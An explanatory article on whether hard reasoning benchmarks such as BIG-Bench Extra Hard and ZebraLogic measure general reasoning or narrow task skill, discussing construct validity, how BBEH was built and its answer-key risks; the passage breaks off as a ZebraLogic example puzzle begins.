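# BIG-Bench Extra Hard, ZebraLogic and other hard reasoning benchmarks: do they measure general reasoning or narrow task skill?

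## What reasoning benchmarks are and what it means to measure general reasoning

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how well language models draw conclusions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH; Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) contains 23 varied tasks, including sorting words in an altered alphabet and keeping track of dancers who swap partners. ZebraLogic uses only one kind of task. It consists of 1,000 computer-generated logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. People cite scores on both benchmarks as evidence of how well a model reasons, but a high score might reflect either good reasoning or a great deal of practice at similar puzzles, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

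### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes modern language models as machine learning systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the biggest models have billions or possibly trillions of them. This description does not mention reasoning, but a next-word predictor can answer questions because a question followed by its answer is also a piece of text, so a good continuation of a question is its answer.

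For a long time, researchers tested machine learning models by splitting one dataset in two, training on the first part and measuring predictions on the second. The test measured what the model was trained to do, so it was fairly clear what a score meant. Kearns describes how this changed once models trained on internet text proved useful for summarising, translating and many other tasks. Researchers began to write tests of particular capabilities, with questions that did not come from the same source as the training data. A set of logic puzzles is meant to measure something other than next-word prediction, so researchers need evidence that it does.

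*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer. The benchmark itself contains only the task and the metric, so any claim about the phenomenon is an interpretation of the result.

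### From BIG-Bench to BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) appeared in 2022 and was meant to test models beyond what they could then do. Its 450 authors, from 132 institutions, contributed 204 tasks on subjects from physics to social bias. At first, the best models averaged under 20 on a scale where 0 is poor performance and human experts would score close to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024).

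BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a selection of tasks from that collection. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the selection rules. The rules excluded every task that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no baseline from human raters, or a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. That left 23 tasks and, after sampling, 6,511 questions.

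These rules select tasks that were hard for the models of 2022 and easy to mark, whether or not they call for reasoning. The selected tasks include Boolean expressions and logical deduction, which anyone would call reasoning, but also movie recommendation and spotting sarcasm. Kazemi and colleagues count humour and common sense among the reasoning skills that BBH draws on. That wider usage can be defended, but it needs a separate argument because the tasks were not selected for reasoning. The research group Epoch AI describes the BBH problems as crafted to avoid shortcuts, but according to Kazemi and colleagues, the shape-recognition task had one, since three line commands always meant a triangle.

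BBH nevertheless became the usual test of general reasoning, and scores on it climbed quickly. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, matched or beat the human raters on 17 of the 23 tasks. By the time Kazemi and colleagues wrote, the leading models were scoring above 90% and developers had stopped including BBH in their reports on new models. The benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

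### Chain-of-thought and reasoning models

Part of that climb came from a change in how researchers asked the questions. When asked for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )", a model can reply "False" at once, or it can first write that "not not True" is True and then that "not True" is False. Writing out the steps in this way is called chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that sufficiently large models would do this if the prompt contained a few worked examples. The technique breaks a problem into steps and lets the model use more computation on problems that need more steps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47%.

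Worked examples can raise a model's score even when their reasoning is wrong, so the gain may not come from teaching the model to reason. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on BBH with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. Each prompt began with three worked examples, whose reasoning was either sound or rewritten as nonsense that still ended in the right answer. One nonsensical example evaluated a Boolean expression on the premise that English does not permit multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, sound examples did best, nonsensical ones came close behind, and both beat prompting for the answer alone. At least three of the original BBH example sets already contained mistakes, including a line of arithmetic in which −41 became −61 but the final answer was still correct.

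This result concerns only the examples in the prompt, not the working the model then wrote, and it comes from a single early-generation model. But it is good evidence that changing the prompt can raise a model's score without improving its logic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions more generally that long written working can still go wrong, and that what matters is whether the steps lead to answers that hold up when checked.

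A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, without needing examples in the prompt. According to *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), OpenAI's o1 was the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train such a model, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to match o1. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that the rewards come from domains such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Reasoning models differ in their training from the chat models that developers build them from. Most do not obviously differ in internal structure, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*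 (2025) points out.

A logic grid puzzle has a single answer that a program can check, which makes it convenient for both testing and training models. This matters when interpreting benchmark results.

### Two readings of a high score

A model with a high score may have general reasoning, an ability to draw conclusions that carries over to kinds of problem it has not practised. It may instead have narrow task skill, which depends on practice with a particular task type or format and does not carry over.

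Both readings accept that the model got the answers right, and neither implies cheating. Someone who has solved ten thousand sudokus is good at sudoku, but that skill may not extend to planning a railway timetable. A model's ability might also fall between the two readings, transferring from one kind of deduction puzzle to another but not to judgements about cause and effect. It is therefore often more useful to ask how far an ability transfers than which reading is correct.

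The AI researcher François Chollet has drawn a related distinction between skill at a task and efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system started with, experience is how much practice it has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the new tasks lie from that practice. The definition includes all three because developers with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill. Two models might both score 80% on a set of puzzles, one after a hundred examples and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, but the benchmark scores wouldn't show the difference.

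Chollet's distinction differs slightly from the one between general reasoning and narrow task skill. A model trained on much of the internet could learn to reason about unfamiliar problems, and so have general reasoning, but still do badly on efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that Chollet's definition is tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle that it may end up measuring aptitude at that class. This is the same suspicion raised about ZebraLogic, even though the designers of Chollet's test built it to avoid that problem.

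### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models existed. They cannot measure a trait such as openness to experience directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. Such a trait or ability is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity in 1955. It covers several narrower questions, all of which apply to reasoning tests.

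Face validity, the simplest of them, is whether a test looks on its surface like a test of the right thing. A logic grid puzzle clearly has it, because nobody could solve one honestly without making deductions. Movie recommendation looks much less like a test of reasoning.

Content validity is how well a benchmark covers the ability it is meant to measure. If reasoning includes judgements about time, space and cause as well as deduction, a benchmark made up entirely of logic grid puzzles leaves most of it out. Coverage also depends on the choice of individual questions. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

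Convergent and discriminant validity both concern correlations between test scores. Kearns illustrates them with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical reasoning, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other, which is convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires MATH scores to correlate less with geography trivia scores than with FrontierMath scores. If the two correlations are equally strong, they don't show a specifically mathematical ability, and both benchmarks may simply measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

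The same idea can be written as x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, f is the list of its underlying abilities, L is a table of weights showing how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e contains the errors, including anything peculiar to a single benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. If benchmarks a and b measure reasoning and benchmark d does not, a and b should both have positive weights on the reasoning ability, and d should have a smaller weight than either.

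Criterion validity is the extent to which a test score predicts performance outside the test. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The choice makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better, which has to be checked on actual tax forms.

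### How often benchmark builders make the case

Bean and colleagues studied how much of this work benchmark builders do. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of those, and human reviewers narrowed the remaining 522 to 445 benchmarks. Then 29 experts read the papers and filled in a codebook for each one, covering the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the authors' claims.

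Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Reasoning, which accounted for 18.5% of the benchmarks, is an obvious candidate for a contested definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, even though a suggestion that its design better captured what users want was enough to count. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, the minimum needed to claim convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

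These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a definition is contested. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The overall picture remains poor even with these limitations.

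In the review's worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They object to the inference from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which GSM8K's description encourages but does not justify. BBH, BBEH and ZebraLogic all encourage the same inference.

### The case for a nomological network

The philosopher Freiesleben argues that a benchmark for a complex ability must start with a nomological network, an explicit set of relations between the ability and other measurable things. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network, much as a scientific term gets its meaning from the theory around it. A test is valid, in their view, if its scores show the relations the network specifies.

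For reasoning, he borrows a web from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three layers. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, including reasoning, are in the middle. A general factor at the top accounts for why the capabilities correlate across people. A researcher who adopts this web would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and then test that score against the theory's predictions, for example that it should rise with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. BBH was built in nearly the reverse order, starting from whichever tasks were hard but easy to mark.

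Freiesleben prefers this account to two rivals. On the causal account, which he takes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models at present. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but nothing yet that corresponds robustly to reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reply that we should then stop talking about reasoning in models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because the word can still help people describe and predict a model's behavior.

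In the inferential account, due to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they put it to. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity too broad, since it includes even the ethical consequences of using a test, and that the account explains little about what the test measures. He notes that Kane himself turned to nomological networks for theoretical constructs.

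Freiesleben is right that a benchmark without stated expectations cannot fail, and a test of validity that cannot fail is not worth much. It is harder to know what to conclude when the expectations do fail. If models with excellent reasoning scores turn out to have terrible working memory, the reasoning benchmark may be bad, or the web of expectations, which psychologists drew up for people, may not fit language models. Freiesleben admits that there is no straightforward way to tell, and suggests suspecting the benchmark first because benchmark design is immature. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does little to stop someone from redrawing the web until the scores fit. Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size" also retains some force. Freiesleben replies that a real ability behind the scores would produce correlations, among other things,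 so checking for them is at least necessary.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring breadth instead of a hidden ability such as intelligence or reasoning. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, and Q is a distribution that gives each task its weight, the model's generality is the average of f(t) over Q. In support, the paper shows that ARC-AGI scores agree poorly with LMArena, a ranking of models by human preference. That comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, since people may prefer a chatbot for its politeness. Someone also still has to choose Q. An average over 23 tasks measures breadth only if they fairly represent the tasks that matter, which is again a question of content validity. Dhar and colleagues note that an average can also hide where models fail, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore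 add a measure of how cleanly success declines as difficulty rises.

### What each reading predicts

Whichever of these accounts one prefers, the two readings of a high score lead to different expectations about what researchers should observe.

| Test | If the score reflects general reasoning | If the score reflects narrow task skill |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on other benchmarks | Models that do well also do well on reasoning tests of other types, and this link is stronger than the link to tests of plain knowledge | Scores agree across tests of the same type and format, and agree weakly or not at all elsewhere |
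| Scores on altered questions | New names or wording make little difference as long as the logic stays the same | Scores fall when the surface changes, even though the logic has not |
| Training on one task type | Scores also rise on kinds of problem absent from the training | Scores rise on the practised type and stay flat on the others |

The first test is weaker than it looks because general reasoning is not the only thing that could produce agreement between benchmarks. A large model with varied training may have learned hundreds of separate narrow skills, which would give it high scores everywhere without any common ability. Some studies find a general factor in benchmark scores, a single statistical dimension behind much of the variation between models, but Kearns argues that it appears to be largely a proxy for model size. Disagreement between benchmarks would be more informative,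 provided that an awkward answer format or a gap in knowledge had not lowered one of the scores.

Failure on altered questions is also more informative than success. It seems that changing Sophie to Ahmed in an arithmetic problem shouldn't affect a general reasoner, yet Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrases or name changes shifted scores drastically. A model whose scores hold steady may have mastered only one type of puzzle, such as logic grids, whatever names appear in it. The changes must keep the difficulty the same, since anybody does worse on harder questions.

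Training experiments fit the definitions most closely, because both concern whether an ability carries over from one kind of task to another. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* cites studies that found only limited transfer from automatically checkable domains to other reasoning tasks, as would be expected if the models had learned narrow task skills. Positive results need careful interpretation, since a model might learn from puzzles to write longer working or follow an answer format, and so score better elsewhere without drawing better inferences. Negative results are also limited, because a model may learn a narrow skill on top of a general ability it already had. The lack of transfer would then show what that round of training taught, but not what the model could do before it.

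## How BIG-Bench Extra Hard was built

Whether a BBEH score counts as evidence of general reasoning depends on what its questions require and why its builders chose them. Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, started from BBH rather than from a theory of reasoning. They listed BBH's faults and made a harder replacement for each of its 23 tasks.

### The faults of BBH

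Random guessing scored too high on BBH. Eight of its tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had three to five. Kearns lists the number of options for most of the tasks, ranging from two for causal judgement and sports understanding to 19 for counting objects. A guesser gets half of the two-option questions right and at least a fifth of those with three to five options. Even with a score of zero on the other ten tasks, the guesser would average about 22% over the whole benchmark.

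BBH also had shortcuts. A triangle always took three line commands, and a single line of Python could solve any of the Boolean expressions. The questions were short, averaging about 700 characters. Most needed only a few steps, because that was enough to make them hard for the models of 2022. Kazemi and colleagues also thought the range of skills, though wide, could be wider.

A high guessing rate narrows the range of meaningful scores, but anyone who knows the rate can adjust for it. Short questions with few steps are just easy. A shortcut is a worse fault than either because a model can use it to answer correctly without the ability being tested, and nobody can tell from the score whether it did.

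Two features of BBH seemed worth keeping. It was varied, and a program could mark every answer with a few simple rules.

### The 23 replacements

Each new task comes from the same domain as the task it replaces and is meant to test similar skills, or more of them. Every task has 200 questions except Disambiguation QA, which has 120, for a total of 4,520. A smaller version, BBEH Mini, has 20 randomly chosen questions per task and is cheaper to run.

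The table lists Kazemi and colleagues' skill labels for each task, slightly shortened. The corresponding BBH task's name is in brackets where it differs.

| BBEH task | What the model has to do | Skill labels |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA (Logical Deduction) | Decide whether a statement follows from facts and conflicting rules | Deduction, learning on the fly, many steps |
| Boolean Expressions | Find the one true expression among five | Logic, many steps |
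| Buggy Tables (Penguins in a Table) | Rebuild a garbled table from a description of the fault, then calculate from it | Data structures, learning on the fly, finding details in long text |
| Causal Understanding (Causal Judgement) | Judge what caused an event, or whether a cause was necessary or sufficient | Causal, logical and counterfactual reasoning |
| Disambiguation QA | Work out what the pronouns in a passage refer to | Common sense, linguistic knowledge |
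| Dyck Languages | Find the first mistake in a worked attempt to close a row of brackets | Data structures, finding errors |
| Geometric Shapes | Name all the shapes that a list of drawing commands produces | Spatial and geometric reasoning, distractors |
| Hyperbaton | Infer the adjective order of an invented variety of English and apply it | Induction, going against a strong prior, linguistic knowledge |
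| Linguini (Salient Translation Errors) | Infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples | Induction, linguistic knowledge |
| Movie Recommendation | Choose the set of films that a group of people would like | Reasoning through knowledge |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Evaluate long expressions that use newly defined operators | Learning on the fly, many steps |
| NYCC (Ruin Names) | Pick the funniest caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon described in words | Humour, common sense |
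| Object Counting | Count one type of object in a very long list | Long context, finding details, distractors |
| Object Properties (Colored Objects) | Keep track of objects whose properties change over several rounds | Tracking over time, long-range dependency |
| SARC Triples (Snarks) | Judge whether each of three Reddit replies is sarcastic | Common sense and sarcasm, composition |
| Shuffled Objects | Keep track of who holds what through a long series of swaps | Tracking over time, long context, long-range dependency |
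| Spatial Reasoning (Navigate) | Follow moves across a map and name the object at the end | Spatial reasoning, many steps, long-range dependency |
| SportQA (Sports Understanding) | Answer multi-part questions about sport | Knowledge-intensive reasoning, composition |
| Temporal Sequences | Find meeting times that fit several calendars | Temporal understanding, constraint satisfaction |
| Time Arithmetic (Date Understanding) | Chain together several calculations with dates | Temporal reasoning, composition |
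| Web of Lies | Work out which people are telling the truth | Logic, many steps |
| Word Sorting | Sort words in an altered alphabet, or find the mistake in a worked sort | Applying algorithms, going against a strong prior, finding errors |
| Zebra Puzzles (Formal Fallacies) | Solve a logic grid puzzle that includes irrelevant clues | Constraint satisfaction, many steps, distractors, long-range dependency |

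Kazemi and colleagues wrote new code to generate the questions for about half of these tasks. They reran existing generators at harder settings for BoardgameQA and Zebra Puzzles. They wrote Disambiguation QA by hand and adapted most of the rest from published datasets.

Some BBEH tasks differ greatly from the BBH tasks they replaced, even though they are in "the same domain." In BBH's formal fallacies task, a model judges whether someone else's argument is valid, while in the zebra puzzles that replaced it, the model searches for an arrangement that fits every clue. The bracket task changed from closing a row of brackets to finding the mistake in another solver's working. If a model scores 90% on BBH and 50% on BBEH, the drop therefore doesn't show how well the same abilities handle harder problems, because the abilities being tested have also changed.

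### Raising the difficulty

To make sure the new tasks were hard, Kazemi and colleagues used a procedure they call semi-adversarial. They tested each draft task on two reference models that were strong for the time and quick to run. Gemini 1.5 Flash represented general-purpose models, and an experimental Gemini Thinking model represented reasoning models. If a task was too easy, they added a new kind of difficulty or replaced the task, and repeated this until both models scored below 70%.

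The developers mostly looked only at the reference model's scores, but for Boolean Expressions they also had to look at its answers. The BBH version contained expressions such as "(not True) or False". They tried to make these harder by adding clauses, but the model's accuracy stayed high however many they added. When they read its answers, they found that it was writing a line of Python to evaluate the whole expression, which works regardless of the expression's length.

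So they replaced some of the clauses with statements that the model has to judge true or false. An expression might contain "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" in place of "True", or "24 - 2 is greater than 48 / 2" in place of "False". In the final version, code builds five long expressions out of "and", "or" and "not", and the model has to find the only one that is true. Random guessing scores 20% on average. GPT-4o scored 22.5%, and o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting, scored 67.0%.

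Many models can easily judge each of these statements on its own, so GPT-4o's near-chance score probably has little to do with gaps in its factual knowledge. Even after the change, a model could still use code by turning each statement into True or False and giving the result to Python. That would be a sensible approach, and arguably a better sign of reasoning than working through forty brackets without code.

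Multistep Arithmetic is difficult because it uses operators invented for the question. In one sample, `a @ b` equals (a − b) × b if `a [] b` is less than 2, and (b − a) × a otherwise, where `[]` is another invented operator with its own definition. Operators can also be chained, with each one applied to the result so far and the number on the right, so `1 @*+ 4` means ((1 @ 4) × 4) + 4. If `1 [] 4` is less than 2, then 1 @ 4 is −12 and the whole expression equals −44. Otherwise, 1 @ 4 is 3 and the expression equals 16. The sample question has three long nested expressions like this, with some numbers spelled out as words. The model has to add two of them and subtract the third, and an early mistake carries through to the later steps.

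A model cannot have memorised what `@` means here, so a high score is some evidence of general reasoning. But code generates these questions, so a developer could also generate many similar ones, each with different operators, and train a model on them. That model might become excellent at arithmetic with invented symbols without improving much at other kinds of reasoning.

In one half of Word Sorting, the model sorts a list of words using an altered alphabet. In a sample question, p and r swap places in the English alphabet, so the order runs o, r, q, p, s and "squid" comes before "spider". Most words stay where they were, because two words change order only if both have p, q or r at the first letter where they differ. A model that reverts to the ordinary alphabet will therefore sort most of the list correctly but still give a wrong answer. Kazemi and colleagues call this going against a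 strong prior, meaning that habits from training pull the model towards a wrong answer. The other half of the task gives the model a worked sort and asks it to find the mistake. GPT-4o scored 22.0% on the two halves together, and o3-mini (high) scored 77.5%.

Of the three tasks, Word Sorting best distinguishes general reasoning from narrow task skill. A model that had learned only the usual order of English words would fail it, while one that had learned how to sort should cope with a new alphabet. But altered alphabets are easy to generate, so the task loses this advantage once developers start training on them.

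### How much harder the questions became

Averaged over tasks, BBEH's inputs are about six times as long as BBH's, and they are longer for all but two tasks. To estimate how much more thinking the questions needed, Kazemi and colleagues measured the length of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. These were about seven times as long as on BBH and were longer on every task.

Answer length is a rough proxy for thinking. A model that copies out a long list before counting it writes a lot without reasoning much. In some long answers, the model ran past the length it could handle and its text degenerated before it reached an answer. This happened so often on Shuffled Objects that Kazemi and colleagues left the task out when they compared models' gains with answer length. The increase in length shows that the questions require more work, but not that the extra work is reasoning.

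The benchmark was also hard for models that had not been used to build it. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 23.9% of all questions correctly, and the best reasoning model, o3-mini (high), answered 54.2%. DeepSeek R1 passed 70% on three tasks. The paper's results show o3-mini (high) passing 70% on five (Movie Recommendation, Multistep Arithmetic, Object Counting, Time Arithmetic and Word Sorting), although its text gives the number as four. No other model in the comparison passed 70% on any task. These results date from early 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 31B has since reached 74.4%, according to the leaderboard site LLM Stats.

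BBEH largely removed the guessing problem, since random answers score 8.4%. But the test is so hard that it measures almost nothing about reasoning in a model of about seven billion parameters. *ReSyn* (2026) compared a model of that size with a strategy of always giving a task's most common answer. The strategy did better overall, and the model beat it on only three of the 23 tasks.

### The bias from selecting against two models

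Kazemi and colleagues caution that their method steers the benchmark towards the failures of the particular reference models they used. If their model had not used Python on the Boolean expressions, they say, they might only have made the expressions longer, leaving the task too easy for any model that did use Python. They also caution that the reference models are hard to compare fairly with others, because the tasks were changed until those models did badly.

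BIG-Bench Extra Hard addresses the worry about steering by arguing that language models have similar architectures and training, so what is hard for one should be hard for the rest. The researchers also chose strong reference models and tried not to tailor the tasks too closely to particular failures. They expect any unfairness from the steering to disappear when newer versions of the reference models come out.

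The results support the first reply on difficulty, but they don't show that the difficulty comes from reasoning. If models resemble one another, they may share weaknesses that have little to do with reasoning, such as failing in very long answers, and a task built around a shared weakness would be hard for all of them. On fairness, a newer Gemini model would not have been used to select the tasks, but it might well have some of the same tendencies as the older one that was, so its disadvantage should shrink with each version rather than disappear at once.

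Research on image recognition shows how large such a handicap can get. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures whose builders used one model, CLIP ViT-L/14, as a filter. That model came last of the 103 tested on a sample of the set. The effect should be much milder in BBEH, because its builders selected whole tasks rather than single questions. The Gemini Thinking model still answered 32.8% of BBEH's questions correctly, close to DeepSeek R1's 34.9%. But Gemini's 21-point deficit against o3-mini (high) is not a clean measure of which model reasons better.

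### Does BBEH cover general reasoning?

The argument that BBEH tests general reasoning depends on its breadth. Kazemi and colleagues identified eleven broad skills in BBH's tasks, including temporal, spatial and causal understanding, humour, deduction and arithmetic. They then listed twelve more that they wanted to include, such as learning a new rule from the question, inferring a pattern from examples, and finding errors in someone else's working. Few other reasoning benchmarks are designed to cover such a wide range of skills.

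However, they assigned the labels themselves, and the labels are of different kinds. Induction is a way of drawing conclusions, humour is a subject, and "long context" describes the question rather than the solver. Coverage is also uneven, with six tasks labelled as many-step reasoning but only one each as causal reasoning and humour. A model that does badly on NYCC, the humour task, may be bad at humour or merely bad at guessing which captions people preferred, and BBEH has no second humour task to help distinguish the two.

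Some tasks depend heavily on knowledge. A model that has no information about a film cannot work out who would like it, however well it reasons, and SportQA's questions combine reasoning with what Kazemi and colleagues call a high amount of sports knowledge. People reason with what they know, so a test that required no knowledge would be artificial. But when a test does require knowledge, a low score could reflect missing facts or weak reasoning. Separating the two would require a separate test of the model's knowledge of the relevant facts.

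Other tasks are harder because they bundle several questions into one. In SARC Triples, a model must judge whether each of three Reddit replies is sarcastic, and it must get all three right. If it judges each reply correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its score is p³. Under that assumption, GPT-4o's 38.5% corresponds to about 73% on single replies, and a model would need about 89% on single replies to reach 70% on the task. The grouping makes the score much lower, though the sarcasm in each reply is no harder to detect.

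Longer problems have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step problem correctly about 60% of the time, and a 100-step problem about 37% of the time. Reliability over many steps is a real part of reasoning, and users care about it a great deal. But lengthening a task can make it harder without requiring any new kind of inference.

In extreme cases, length can affect a task's score more than the skill the task is meant to test. On Geometric Shapes, DeepSeek R1 scored 1.5%, below the 6.2% expected from random guessing, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, scored 41.5%. The small model is unlikely to understand shapes so much better. Kazemi and colleagues checked scores below chance and found that most came from models whose answers degenerated before they gave a final result. Such failures matter to users, but they are poor evidence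 about spatial reasoning.

BoardgameQA is better evidence that the benchmark tests reasoning. Its questions contain facts, rules that may contradict one another, and an order of preference among the rules. The model must say whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. Kazemi and colleagues made the task harder mainly by requiring six to eight steps of inference. The correct answer was "unknown" for only a third of the statements, yet GPT-4o gave that answer 82.4% of the time and o3-mini (high) 65.5%. These models often failed to find a proof that existed, which almost anyone would call a failure of reasoning. DeepSeek R1, which answered "unknown" 39.7% of the time, had the best score at 75.5%.

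BBEH is therefore a broad test of difficult language tasks, many of which need reasoning. High scores on all 23 tasks would be good evidence that a model can do more than solve puzzles, though it might have been trained on many of them separately. A middling overall score is much less informative, because it could result from weak reasoning, missing knowledge or answers that ran too long.

### Errors in the answer key

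An error in the answer key lowers the score of a model that answered correctly. Such errors could also have helped a task pass BBEH's difficulty check. If more than 30% of a task's official answers were wrong, even a model that solved every question would score below 70%, and the task would look hard enough to keep.

Kazemi and colleagues did some manual cleaning on every example in Causal Understanding. They adapted the other published datasets with code, which can reformat or combine old questions without detecting wrong answers.

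No one seems to have published an independent audit of BBEH's individual answers. The closest check is a rerun of GPT-4o on all 23 tasks in August 2025 by Inspect Evals, a library of benchmark code hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. The plain average of its task scores was 22.1%, compared with 22.8% in the original results. The largest gap was on Zebra Puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 24.0% instead of 32.0%. This is reassuring about the scoring, but it can't reveal wrong answers because both runs used the same answer key. The library's changelog up to February 2026 lists no corrections to answers.

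Errors in other benchmarks suggest where BBEH's are likely to be. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older datasets, including GSM8K, were copied into newer benchmarks whose builders had assumed the old answers were correct. BBEH's adapted tasks run the same risk. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that selecting items a model gets wrong also selects mislabeled items. In its sample of 598 ImageNet-Hard images, automated judges considered 23.2% of the labels wrong. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. These figures should not be applied to BBEH, because its builders selected whole tasks and used code to compute many of the answers.

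At most about a tenth of the reference answers for Object Counting can be wrong, because o3-mini (high) scored 90.0% on the task and a model would seldom match a wrong count by accident. The error rate for Causal Understanding could be higher. Seven models, from Gemma 3 27B to o3-mini (high), all scored between 51.5% and 54.5% on it, although their scores on other tasks differed enormously. They may all find causation equally difficult, but their scores could also be this close if many of the reference answers were debatable.

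*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) distinguishes careless labels from questions with unclear instructions and questions on which reasonable people disagree. One of BBEH's causal questions seems to be the last kind. A reagent drips into a tank until the tank overflows, and the model must say whether the last drop was a necessary cause. Without that drop, the tank would not have overflowed at that moment, but the next drop would have made it overflow. BBEH accepts only one answer, though a careful reader could defend either.

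## How ZebraLogic generates puzzles and grades their difficulty

ZebraLogic avoids disputes of this kind because the program that writes each puzzle also checks that exactly one arrangement fits the clues. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark to study how accuracy changes as problems get harder. All the puzzles are the same type, so a gap in a model's knowledge of films or sport can't explain why it does worse on the hard ones.

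### Puzzles as constraint satisfaction problems

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of unknowns, the values each unknown can take, and constraints that the chosen values must satisfy together. School timetabling and logic grid puzzles are both examples. A ZebraLogic puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N values, one for each house. If h(tea) is the number of the house where someone drinks tea, solving the puzzle means finding h for every value of every attribute.

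In every puzzle, no two houses share a value, so h(tea) and h(milk) must differ, and so must h(Eric) and h(Peter). The other constraints come from the clues. *ZebraLogic* (2024), the article that first announced the benchmark on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the types of clue, each of which can be written as a short formula.

| Type of clue | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Found at | The tea drinker lives in house 3 | h(tea) = 3 |
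| Not at | The musician does not drink tea | h(musician) ≠ h(tea) |
| Same house | The musician drinks tea | h(musician) = h(tea) |
| Directly left or right | The green house is directly left of the white one | h(green) = h(white) − 1 |
| Side by side | The coffee drinker lives next to the tea drinker | h(coffee) − h(tea) is 1 or −1 |
| Somewhere left or right | The cat owner lives somewhere to the left of Eric | h(cat) < h(Eric) |
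| One or two between | One house stands between Eric and the cat owner | h(Eric) − h(cat) is 2 or −2 (3 or −3 for two houses) |

Every formula compares a position with another position or with a fixed number. No clue contains an "if" or an "either … or", so the puzzles test only a small part of deductive reasoning.

### A small puzzle, solved

Lin and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a puzzle about three neighbours called Eric, Peter and Arnold. One drinks milk, one water and one tea. Their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The clues, slightly shortened, are:

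1. Arnold is not in house 1.
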